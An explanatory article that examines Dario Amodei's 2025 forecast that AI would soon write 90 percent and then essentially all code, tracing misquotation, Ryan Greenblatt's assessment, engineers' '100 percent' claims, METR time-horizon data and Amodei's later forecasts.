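# The 2025 prediction that AI would soon write nearly all code, and how it fared

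## What Amodei predicted in March 2025

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 10 March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Writing code had long been skilled, well-paid human work.

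Newspapers and bloggers quoted the forecast widely, and its dates were close enough that anyone could check it that September. Checking it was hard, though, because Amodei never said which code he meant. People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether he had been right.

### The words and their setting

Amodei made the forecast while answering a question about jobs. In the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the Council's president, Mike Froman, asked where Amodei stood between a future in which people can do far more than they can now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa collecting a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix that would depend on policy. After discussing medicine, he said he had "a fair amount of concern" about employment and used programming as his example because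 AI was making some of its fastest progress there.

Amodei said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months," referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." Counted from that evening, the first prediction was due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026.

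Amodei committed himself much more firmly to the 90 percent than to the "essentially all". He said "I think we'll be there" about the first, which states an expectation, but only "we may be" about the second. Someone could say that of an event they gave a one-in-three chance, and they wouldn't be wrong if it didn't happen. He put no probability on either claim. Earlier in the evening he had described himself as "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, but about a different prediction, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years.

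Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later estimated how confident Amodei was in the 90 percent claim. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 post, he reasoned that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half, and so might give the event roughly a 65 percent chance of happening within six. This is a guess about what Amodei believed, though a reasonable one. On that reading, Amodei would have given even the firmer claim about a one-in-three chance of missing its date.

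Amodei also said that programmers would still specify what the software was for, make the overall design decisions, work out how new code should fit with code other people had written, and judge whether a design was secure. As long as AI was bad at these tasks, he expected it to make human programmers more productive. He added that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems," in programming and then in every other industry, but he gave no date. A company could therefore reach his 90 percent, or even his "essentially all", and still employ all its engineers.

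### How the press repeated it

Within four days, news reports had begun to drop Amodei's "may". *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), published in Fortune on 13 March, quoted his twelve-month sentence correctly. But the photo caption turned this into a flat prediction that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year, and the summary line shortened the period to "within months". A day later, in Entrepreneur, *‘I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.’* (Shibu, 2025) reported Amodei as saying that AI would write "every line of code within the next year", and gave his actual words further down. Business Insider's opening sentence used "could" but left out "essentially". It said that AI could be writing "all of the code in our software in a year", and Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprinted it a year later.

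These small changes greatly affect what evidence would refute the prediction. A single line typed by a person anywhere would refute "every line" but not "essentially all", and "may be" is hard to refute with any evidence.

Some reports also got the dates wrong. In September 2025 the news site Futurism shortened the timeline for "essentially all" from twelve months to three, in a passage that The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?* quotes. Fortune (2026) made the opposite error, giving the forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months. Greenblatt thinks the 90 percent prediction failed, but he complains in the Redwood Research post that people often misread what Amodei said, and gives the omission of "may" as his example.

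### How code reaches a shared codebase

Knowing how programmers work helps show what the forecast left open. A software project is kept in a codebase, a collection of files that many people change at once. A programmer edits a private copy and records each set of changes as a commit. When the work is ready, the programmer bundles one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared version. Usually a colleague reviews it. If the colleague approves, someone merges it, and everyone else then builds on it. Greenblatt defines merged code as code in a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy.

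Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported a month of his own work in these units in a late 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. In thirty days he landed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. Measuring his output by lines written therefore gives a figure about twenty times larger than measuring it by net growth, which was about 2,000 lines.

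Plenty of code is never reviewed or merged. An engineer who wants to plot some results or rename a thousand files might write a short script and run it once. On a generous definition, a typed command that a computer executes immediately is code too. Such one-off code can be useful, and AI research produces a great deal of it.

AI entered this work in stages. Autocomplete tools suggest the rest of the line or the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept. With a chatbot, the programmer asks for code and copies the useful part of the answer into the file. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own practice, dates its chatbot period to 2023–2025 and describes people pasting short snippets into text editors. A coding agent opens and edits the files itself, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, while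 the person sets the task and checks the result. This difference matters for the forecast because an agent can produce whole files without someone at the keyboard for every line, as autocomplete requires.

### What "90 percent of the code" left open

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He was talking about programming as an occupation, in an answer about jobs in general, and went straight on to "every industry", so the natural reading is all code, or at least all professional software. The Information read it that way, writing of "90% of all code". A narrower reading has only slight support in the transcript, where Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding" and "we" was presumably Anthropic. Greenblatt judged the prediction by Anthropic's own code, as Amodei did when he later defended it, but called this the charitable interpretation. He thought the forecast looked substantially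 worse when applied to the whole profession.

Amodei also didn't say which code counts, and this can change the answer as much as the choice of company does. Suppose an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week, 400 of them written by AI, and the AI also writes 3,000 lines of throwaway scripts for her. AI then wrote 40 percent of her merged code but 85 percent of all the code (3,400 of 4,000 lines). The prediction would look clearly wrong if only merged code counts, and close to right if the scripts count too.

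Greenblatt's own rule for the test is closer to the merged count. He would include code produced in work that Anthropic's human employees do or might otherwise have done, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant codebases. He would exclude most one-off scripts and the code that models write as practice during training. Excluding practice code is sensible because a model in training can constantly write programs that no one will ever use, and there would presumably be far more of this code than code typed by people. He would count extra code that no one would have bothered to write without AI, provided it was the sort of code an employee might have written. Such code raises the AI share even when people type as much as before.

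It is also unclear which lines count as AI-written. A file that an agent writes unaided clearly counts. But a programmer may accept an autocomplete suggestion that she was already halfway through typing, or paste in a chatbot's answer and then rewrite half of it, and any count has to attribute those lines to either her or the AI. Lines are also a disputed unit of measurement. In *Dario Amodei*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant defended the number of lines as a natural measure of how much code there is, despite its faults as a measure of productivity. Another objected that anyone can write a trivial script that generates a huge number of lines, so asking how most lines in the world are produced is "just not interesting".

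Amodei's forecast sounded precise because it included a number and a date, but he didn't define its other terms. That is understandable, since he was speaking off the cuff to a foreign-policy audience.

### Where things stood that spring

Anthropic says that before it released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, the share of its merged code written by Claude was "in the low single digits". The company published that figure only in June 2026, by which time the share had passed 80 percent, so Amodei's listeners did not have it. If he meant Anthropic's merged code, he was predicting a rise from a few percent to 90 percent in about half a year.

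The tool that might bring this about was only weeks old, and the models behind it had been poor at the job a few months earlier. Cherny recalled that around the end of 2024 Claude "struggled to generate bash commands without escaping issues", meaning that it made mistakes with the punctuation in simple instructions to the computer. It could work for only seconds or minutes at a time.

There was reason to expect a dramatic change because AI models were improving quickly. The research organisation METR measures models by the length of software task they succeed at about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half. Amodei was extrapolating from this kind of trend, which he called "the exponential" when speaking to Froman.

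Other executives also gave figures. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that AI already produced more than 25 percent of the company's new code. That is many times Anthropic's figure from only weeks earlier, and it seems unlikely that the two companies were counting the same thing. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, said that about a quarter of its current companies had used AI to write 95 percent or more of their code, as LeadDev's *95% AI-written code?* (2025) reported on 20 March. These young companies were starting from an empty codebase, which is much easier for AI than working on a large, old system that thousands of people depend on.

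Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also said 95 percent, but allowed five years for it, in 20VC's *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World* (2025), a podcast episode of 31 March. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said in January that 2025 would bring an AI agent with the abilities of a good mid-level engineer. Arvind Krishna of IBM dissented, telling a conference audience the day after Amodei spoke that the figure would be "more like 20-30%", as Fore reported, because for every simple use there was an equally complicated one where automated programming made no sense. Amodei's percentage was fairly ordinary for an optimist that spring, but his timeline was unusually short, at a tenth of Scott's.

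### Why people worried about AI risk were watching

People concerned with the dangers of advanced AI cared most about the code that AI researchers write to train models and run experiments on them, because AI that can write this code can help to build its own successors. In the essay *AI for AI safety*, from the spring of 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described two feedback loops that could follow. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which in turn improves the labour, at increasing speed. In the other, people use AI labour for safety work, including research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and this lets them use more capable systems safely. Carlsmith fears that the first loop will move faster than the second. Hope for the second loop also rests partly on AI's ability to write code. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues,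 2026) examines a plan that relies on AI agents to write code and run experiments for alignment researchers. Amodei's forecast was also an early check on a much larger one. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027, and Greenblatt took this to imply AI that could do virtually all AI research by itself. In a second post for Redwood Research, in November 2025, he gave that about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027 and looked for shorter-term predictions that would show sooner who was right. The code forecast was the only one he could find from Anthropic or Amodei, and he thought it a poor test, because no one knew how to convert a share of code into an amount of useful work.

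## The six-month deadline: what Anthropic said and what was true in autumn 2025

The six months ran out on 10 September 2025. Anthropic had published no count of its AI-written code, and nobody had a reliable one for the software industry, so people judged the forecast from surveys, executives' remarks and private conversations. This evidence was enough to judge the forecast for the industry, because none of it came near 90 percent. The forecast was harder to judge for Anthropic's own code, and Amodei soon argued that he had been right about that code, at least.

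### The industry as a whole

In early September, slightly before the deadline, reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude how the forecast had held up, and published its answer. Claude gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, it said AI wrote about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into live use. The reporters presumably chose Claude partly as a joke, and a chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence.

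They also quoted Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the start-up Julius AI. He wouldn't have been surprised if AI was writing or first drafting 90 percent of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see and click on. He thought the share was significantly lower for backend code, which runs the infrastructure behind it. The 90 percent figure is imprecise because it includes first drafts, which a programmer may mostly rewrite.

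On the day of the deadline, Futurism published *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, and its verdict was "Not even close." TIME also called the prediction "proven incorrect", but added that AI had improved far more than sceptics had believed possible. TIME was reporting from an Anthropic event in Washington, where the company illustrated this progress with two AI poems about autumn in the city, one from 2018 and a much better one by a current model. The comparison doesn't help in judging a forecast about code. At the same event, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still made a larger forecast, that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027.

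In the ITPro article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, Ross Kelly compared the forecast with what the big technology companies had disclosed. Pichai had put Google's figure at "more than 25 percent." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said that software wrote "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories and some of its projects. Google's figure dated from late 2024 and Microsoft's from April 2025, so they can't show where either company stood in September. Still, Microsoft's share would have had to triple in five months to reach 90 percent, and there was no sign that it had. Kelly also cited surveys in which many programmers said they distrusted AI's output, but these are only weak evidence about the forecast, because people can use a lot of code they don't trust if they check it.

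Assessments published in 2026 were more favorable. In January, Fortune judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic but not for code overall, and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 40 percent of the code at most other businesses. In March, the blog Daring Fireball, which had saved the quotation for a year expecting to laugh at it, concluded that Amodei's only error was that his remarks were "too facile". The tools had improved considerably by then, so a verdict from March 2026 is better evidence about the twelve-month forecast than about the six-month one.

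### "Absolutely true"

Amodei defended his prediction in September, saying that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that he had said something similar months before, and that people thought it had turned out to be wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

Amodei was right that keeping the engineers proved nothing, since he had told the Council on Foreign Relations in March that programmers would still have plenty to do. But the press had mostly objected to the percentage, not the lack of layoffs, and his answer on the percentage was vague. His range of 70 to 90 percent meant that people still wrote between 10 and 30 of every 100 lines. He didn't explain whether the figures described different teams or different ways of counting, or whether he was guessing. Greenblatt, who quotes the remark in the October post for Redwood Research, suspects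 that Amodei had only a rough sense of the fraction. He objects that Amodei implied the prediction had come true while also giving a figure of 70 percent, which would mean it had failed. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson still gave a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

In October Amodei went further, on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. Amodei recalled his prediction and acknowledged that some people thought it was wrong, but said that within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". When Benioff began to check that he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied, "On many teams, not uniformly."

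Amodei's reply withdrew most of what he had just said. If Anthropic's teams all merge about the same amount of code, and AI writes 90 percent of it on a quarter of the teams (surely "many teams") and 37 percent on the rest, the company's average is only about 50 percent. His second statement could therefore be true while the company was far short of 90 percent overall. His first statement had also narrowed the forecast, from "the code" in general to code at Anthropic and some of its customers.

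Few readers would have learned any of this from the news. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) opened by stating without qualification that AI now generated about 90 percent of the code used within the company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams". If AI wrote 90 percent of the code on just over half of the teams, those teams alone would bring the company's average to 45 percent, and it could stay at 50 percent only if the rest hardly used AI. The same article reported Amodei as saying that teams were roughly ten times more productive.

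Boris Cherny, who ran Claude Code, told the American broadcaster NPR that it wrote "most code" at Anthropic. He was better placed than almost anyone to know the percentage, but he declined to give one because the company was "still working on the science" of producing a precise figure. NPR's story, carried by Michigan Public as *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), appeared on 21 October, within days of the Dreamforce interview. It is hard to see how Amodei could have known that 90 percent was "absolutely true" if the head of the product was still working out how to measure it.

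### Greenblatt's check

The next day, 22 October, Greenblatt published his estimate. He concluded that AI was writing around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic teams. Across the whole company, he thought the share of merged lines was "much less than 90%, more like 50%". He thought AI's share of all code of any use, including scripts run only once, was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, but warned that this figure was hard to measure and depended heavily on what was counted.

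Greenblatt says he relied on the transcript of the original forecast, Amodei's remark from September, the Benioff interview and private discussion with Anthropic employees. He also lists a statement he heard from an Anthropic employee at The Curve, a conference, that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code, which he came to regard as "straightforwardly false". The figure of 50 percent must rest mainly on the private discussion, because nothing in the public sources points to it.

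The evidence for this figure is thin. Greenblatt doesn't say how many people he spoke to, which teams they worked on, or whether any of them had seen a company-wide count. He presents the figure as his "current understanding", and no outsider could check it. Some readers of the post thought even 50 percent was too high. One, a programmer with twenty years' experience who had got poor results from AI assistants, suspected that much of the AI's half was code that nothing ever used. Another reader replied that AI had probably been writing half of their own code for a few months.

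Anthropic's later figures support Greenblatt on the main point, though. A company-wide share of about half in October 2025 fits between Anthropic's figures of low single digits for early 2025 and 80-odd percent for May 2026. A share of 90 percent would be higher than the May 2026 figure, so it could be right only if AI's share fell over a winter in which the models got much better, or if Amodei was counting something other than merged code.

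In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth, publishing the results in December (Anthropic 2025). On average, the staff reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. These answers concern shares of work rather than lines of code, so they would be compatible with Claude writing either 50 or 80 percent of merged code. They do describe people who used AI constantly and watched it closely. The staff also said that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, such as building small data dashboards. Code from such work counts under Greenblatt's rule.

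### One team, two answers

A hypothetical team shows how an honest employee could say "90 percent" while Greenblatt said 50. In one month, the team merges 1,000 lines of code, 500 of them written by AI, and produces another 4,000 lines of one-off code, 3,800 of them written by AI. AI therefore wrote 50 percent of the merged code and 86 percent of all the code.

| Code counted | Total lines | Lines AI wrote | AI share |
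|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| One-off code | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| All code | 5,000 | 4,300 | 86% |

Now suppose the team doubles its one-off code the following month, to 8,000 lines, and AI again writes 95 percent of it. AI has then written 8,100 of the team's 9,000 total lines, or 90 percent. The team now meets Amodei's forecast on the wide count, but people still write half of the software it merges by hand, as they did the month before.

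The numbers are invented, but programmers did describe AI as most useful for this sort of disposable code. Colton Voege, an engineer who told NPR he had seen no lasting gain in his efficiency, still thought AI was great for "little tools that you'll use once and then throw away".

Greenblatt accepts that someone could reasonably use the wide count if they made that clear, which Amodei had not done. Greenblatt argues that when people ask how much code an engineer has written, they usually mean something close to merged lines, perhaps with the code for valuable experiments added. This seems right for a forecast about the future of programming as a job, since few people would have been alarmed in March to hear that AI would soon write 90 percent of throwaway scripts.

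### How far off the forecast was

Greenblatt also estimated how late the forecast would be. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half. Writing a little over seven months after the forecast, he expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after it was made, or between December 2025 and June 2026. That is two to three times as long as Amodei's implied median. This is a moderate error for a prediction about such a fast-changing technology, and someone who had expected the share to stay in single digits would have been much further off.

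Greenblatt estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei if both had stated their probabilities in advance. A forecaster wins by one bit by giving twice as much probability as a rival to what happened. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei gave a 35 percent chance to missing the six-month deadline, so Greenblatt would have needed to give the miss 70 percent to win by one bit. Complete certainty would have earned him only about 1.5 bits on that question, so he was claiming a fairly clear win. But he had only predicted that Amodei would be wrong, without giving a full set of probabilities, and Amodei had given none, so the score depends on Greenblatt's own estimates for both of them.

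Greenblatt objected more to Amodei's failure to admit the error than to the error itself. Amodei had called a false statement "absolutely true", qualified it only when Benioff pressed him, and not clearly corrected the record. He also had reasons to want the statement to be true, since it made both his forecast and his company's products look good. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists, who had reported the first thing Amodei said, and he allowed that a careful reader of the whole exchange could come away with nearly the right idea. But he concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, even on a question as simple as how much of Anthropic's code AI writes.

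Greenblatt worried more about Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He thought the company should revise that forecast during 2026 if the evidence went against it, but feared it would be just as slow to admit being wrong. Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe depends partly on people believing what it says about how capable and dangerous its systems are, and shading the truth about something as minor as lines of code makes that harder. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic publish the share of code written by AI, and explain how it measured this, in a formal document such as a system card, the report that an AI company issues alongside a new model. He said he did believe specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because the company had more safeguards there against false statements.

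### Replies to Greenblatt

Greenblatt had remarked in passing that even if AI really wrote 90 percent of the code, it would probably make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader commenting under the Redwood Research post thought this estimate was too low. Greenblatt was counting code that engineers commit to the company's codebases, the reader noted, and engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they submit. The reader argued that if AI wrote 90 percent of such code and productivity hadn't even doubled, the quality of the code must have fallen a long way. The reader would have been "pretty surprised" by a gain of less than about fourfold.

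The objection has some force against the idea that the extra code is junk, but programmers can produce many more lines without lowering their standards. Another programmer in the discussion described small changes in which AI added tests, comments and error handling five times as long as the working code. He thought these additions were worth having, but worth much less per line than the working code. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader had a measurement of productivity at Anthropic that could settle the matter, but both put the gain well below the tenfold one Amodei had claimed.

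Others doubted that judging the forecast by Anthropic's code was as charitable as Greenblatt supposed. They argued that AI ought to do best on routine business software, such as programs for storing and editing customer records, which are much alike from one company to the next. Building a frontier AI model is less repetitive, so AI might write a smaller share of the code at Anthropic than elsewhere. One of the doubters conceded that Anthropic also had unusually good reasons to use its own product and the easiest possible access to it. These advantages seem to have mattered more. The figures that Google and Microsoft had published were well below even Greenblatt's 50 percent, though they were several months older and came from companies with enormous stocks of existing code. The best evidence that AI wrote a larger share elsewhere comes from the Y Combinator start-ups that reported 95 percent,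 but they produce a tiny part of the world's software.

Greenblatt himself made the strongest case for giving Amodei some credit. Amodei had made a prediction about AI that could be proved false by a particular date, which most executives never do. Greenblatt worried that his post would discourage company leaders from making such predictions, and promised to go out of his way to praise any who made meaningful short-term ones. He wanted Anthropic to make more predictions about the next three to twelve months, worded so that anyone could check them afterwards. He suggested that the company predict which software tasks AI could do on its own and how much it would speed up Anthropic's engineers.

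## The twelve-month deadline: engineers who stopped writing code by hand

Amodei's second date, by which AI might be writing essentially all of the code, was 10 March 2026. In the months before it, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI began to announce that they no longer wrote any code. Their claims are credible, but Anthropic's company-wide figure for AI-written code was lower. Amodei had by then moved on to a harder forecast, about AI doing a software engineer's whole job.

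### From suggesting code to working for hours

A programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot often fixes a faulty line by hand, because that is quicker than explaining the problem. A coding agent corrects many of its own errors, and the programmer can describe any others she spots and let the agent fix them. AI can therefore write 100 percent of her code even though it still makes mistakes.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Anthropic links both increases to these abilities.

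Anthropic illustrates the progress with METR's tests, in which the task length rose from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length a "time horizon" and warns that it isn't the time the AI spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

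To estimate a horizon, METR gives a model about 230 tasks, with several attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which p is one half.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
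| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first two rows use estimates that METR (2026) published in January. They put Sonnet 3.7 at one hour, though Anthropic's hour and a half is within the range. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that the figure would drop from 12 hours to about seven if it used only its private tasks. Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor on a handful of published tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can move the result.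 The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

The horizon is also much shorter if the model has to be reliable. METR's post implies that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of only a little over an hour with 80 percent success. An engineer could reasonably give it a day's work, but would need to check the result and expect to send some of it back.

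Still, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is about five times METR's estimate for Sonnet 3.7, so there is little doubt that the models improved a great deal that year. They also improved faster than some specialists expected. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. Within two months, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but warned readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

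### Who said "100 percent"

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made the best-known of these statements, mostly about his own work. In the post of 27 December 2025 that Willison quotes, he said that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line he contributed in the previous thirty days. A month later he wrote that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. On 11 March, the day after Amodei's deadline, he spoke to start-up founders, and Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he had not written a line of code since November.

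Most of the change came after May 2025. *Claude Code's Lead Engineer Now Ships 10-30 PRs Daily, Writes Zero Code* reports that Claude Code wrote about 20 percent of its creator Cherny's code in February 2025, 30 percent in May (two months after Amodei's forecast) and 100 percent in November.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon gave the same answer when someone asked what share of his coding AI did: "100%, I don't write code anymore." He added that programming had always been an unpleasant necessity and that he was glad it was over. He too was describing his own work, not all coding at OpenAI. An unnamed Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June 2026 account had last written code about five months earlier, which would be around the turn of the year.

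Cherny went further in the January post and said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson gave lower figures in the same article by Nolan: 70 to 90 percent company-wide, and about 90 percent for Claude Code, Cherny's product.

Cherny may have been generalising from the people he worked with. *No longer writing code*, another report on the announcements, reproduces the start of his post, where he suggests that the Claude Code team might show where things are headed. The spokesperson's range is the better guide to the whole company, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to lower the number and the range is consistent with the share of just over 80 percent that the company later measured for merged code in May. But the range is twenty points wide, which suggests that nobody there had an exact count in January.

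### Why these engineers are a skewed sample

Cherny is far from a typical programmer. Before he joined Anthropic, he was one of Instagram's most productive engineers and led work on code quality across Meta. He can change Claude Code when it does something that annoys him. He also works mainly on Claude Code, a young codebase that people and AI have built together from the start, whereas many programmers maintain old systems whose original developers left years ago.

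People at AI companies also have a commercial reason to talk up their tools, as Nolan points out. Engineers whose code is 100 percent AI-written are probably more likely to post about it than colleagues at 60 percent, so we would hear a series of "100 percent" statements even if such engineers were a small minority.

A company can have many engineers who no longer write code by hand without AI writing close to 100 percent of its code. The same is true of the "many teams" that Amodei spoke of in October. If these engineers merge a quarter of the company's code, and AI writes 80 percent of the total, their colleagues still write more than a quarter of their own code by hand.

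Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*, raises a similar worry about an example Cherny gave that June. The developer Jared Sumner had used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language. The rewrite took six days, and Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed roughly a year. But Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone else, so he was the best person to notice when the AI made mistakes. Most companies can't assign someone like that to every project.

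None of this means the engineers were exaggerating about their own work. They showed that a skilled person could produce software for months without typing any of the code, which nobody had shown when Amodei spoke in March 2025. Cherny expected most of the industry to report similar numbers "in the coming months", though he said some companies would take longer.

On 10 March 2026, AI was writing essentially all of the code for some individuals but, by Anthropic's own account, not for the company as a whole. The world Amodei described had not arrived, though this doesn't refute him, because he had said only that "we may be" in it.

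### How Amodei judged his own forecast

Amodei returned to the forecast in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he meant by saying that AI was "almost there" for software engineering. Patel objected to measuring progress by lines of code, because compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the lines of software in one sense, and a line count doesn't show how much more productive anyone has become.

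Amodei agreed. He said he had predicted "eight or nine months ago" that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code within three to six months. "That happened, at least at some places," he said, naming Anthropic and many people who used its models. But he called that measure "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean that 90 percent of software engineers would no longer be needed.

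His recollection was slightly off. He had made the forecast eleven months earlier, and had said "the code", not "the lines of code". He also didn't say when Anthropic had reached 90 percent. If it did so in December, for example, the six-month forecast still failed. Even in February the claim was doubtful, because the company's spokesperson had just given 90 percent as the top of a range. He could have been right if he was also counting one-off scripts, but he didn't say whether he was. Still, "at least at some places" was a fairer summary than his "absolutely true" in October. He did not mention the twelve-month forecast, which had about a month left.

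Amodei then set out a series of milestones, which he said people kept confusing:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the code.
2. AI writes 100 percent of the code.
3. AI does 90 percent of software engineering tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100 percent of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

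He thought productivity would be much higher if AI wrote all of the code rather than 90 percent of it. This is plausible, because an engineer who has to keep stopping to write the remaining tenth can't easily supervise several agents at once. He also said engineers would still have jobs after AI took over all of their present tasks, because they could manage the work at a higher level. But he still expected demand for them to fall by 90 percent eventually, though he gave no date.

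The distinctions are sensible, and they match what Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 about the work programmers would keep. They also make the original forecast less impressive. If writing 90 percent of the code is a weak criterion, meeting it, even on time, would have been little evidence of how much AI was changing the work. In the same interview he put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 percent.

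### The new forecast: the whole job

By then Amodei had already made a forecast about the later milestones. At the annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, he said "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from AI doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

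Amodei hedged this forecast even more heavily than the twelve-month forecast of 2025, and the press again made it sound firmer. Reporting from the meeting, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that software engineers were six to twelve months from being "obsolete". That wording turns a forecast about tasks into one about jobs, the same confusion he complained about to Patel a few weeks later.

In the February interview, he gave a longer period in firmer language, telling Patel that, barring some large disruption, he thought AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", or by February 2028 at the latest. The two forecasts are compatible if he thought the January one might come true but expected the February one to. The February forecast is probably the better one to check him against, although the January one got more attention.

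Neither forecast defines what a software engineer's job includes. When Patel said that part of the job was writing long memos about a grand vision, Amodei replied that this was the company's job, not the engineer's. Cherny described the job more broadly that same month when he explained why Anthropic was still hiring developers. In a remark that Willison quotes, he said that someone has to prompt the AI, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. By that description, AI could write every line of code and test every feature without doing the whole job.

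Anthropic's June 2026 account suggests that AI was getting close on the technical part. Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Once, when a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. The 76 percent figure should be treated with some caution, because another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the engineers chose which tasks to hand over.

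People still did the rest of the engineering work. Anthropic said Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps. Cherny said in June that other copies of Claude wrote the prompts in most Claude Code sessions, but Lichtenberg reports that a person still approved the code after Claude reviewed it. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted a study, covered by Ars Technica, in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved, so more code did not lead to more finished software.

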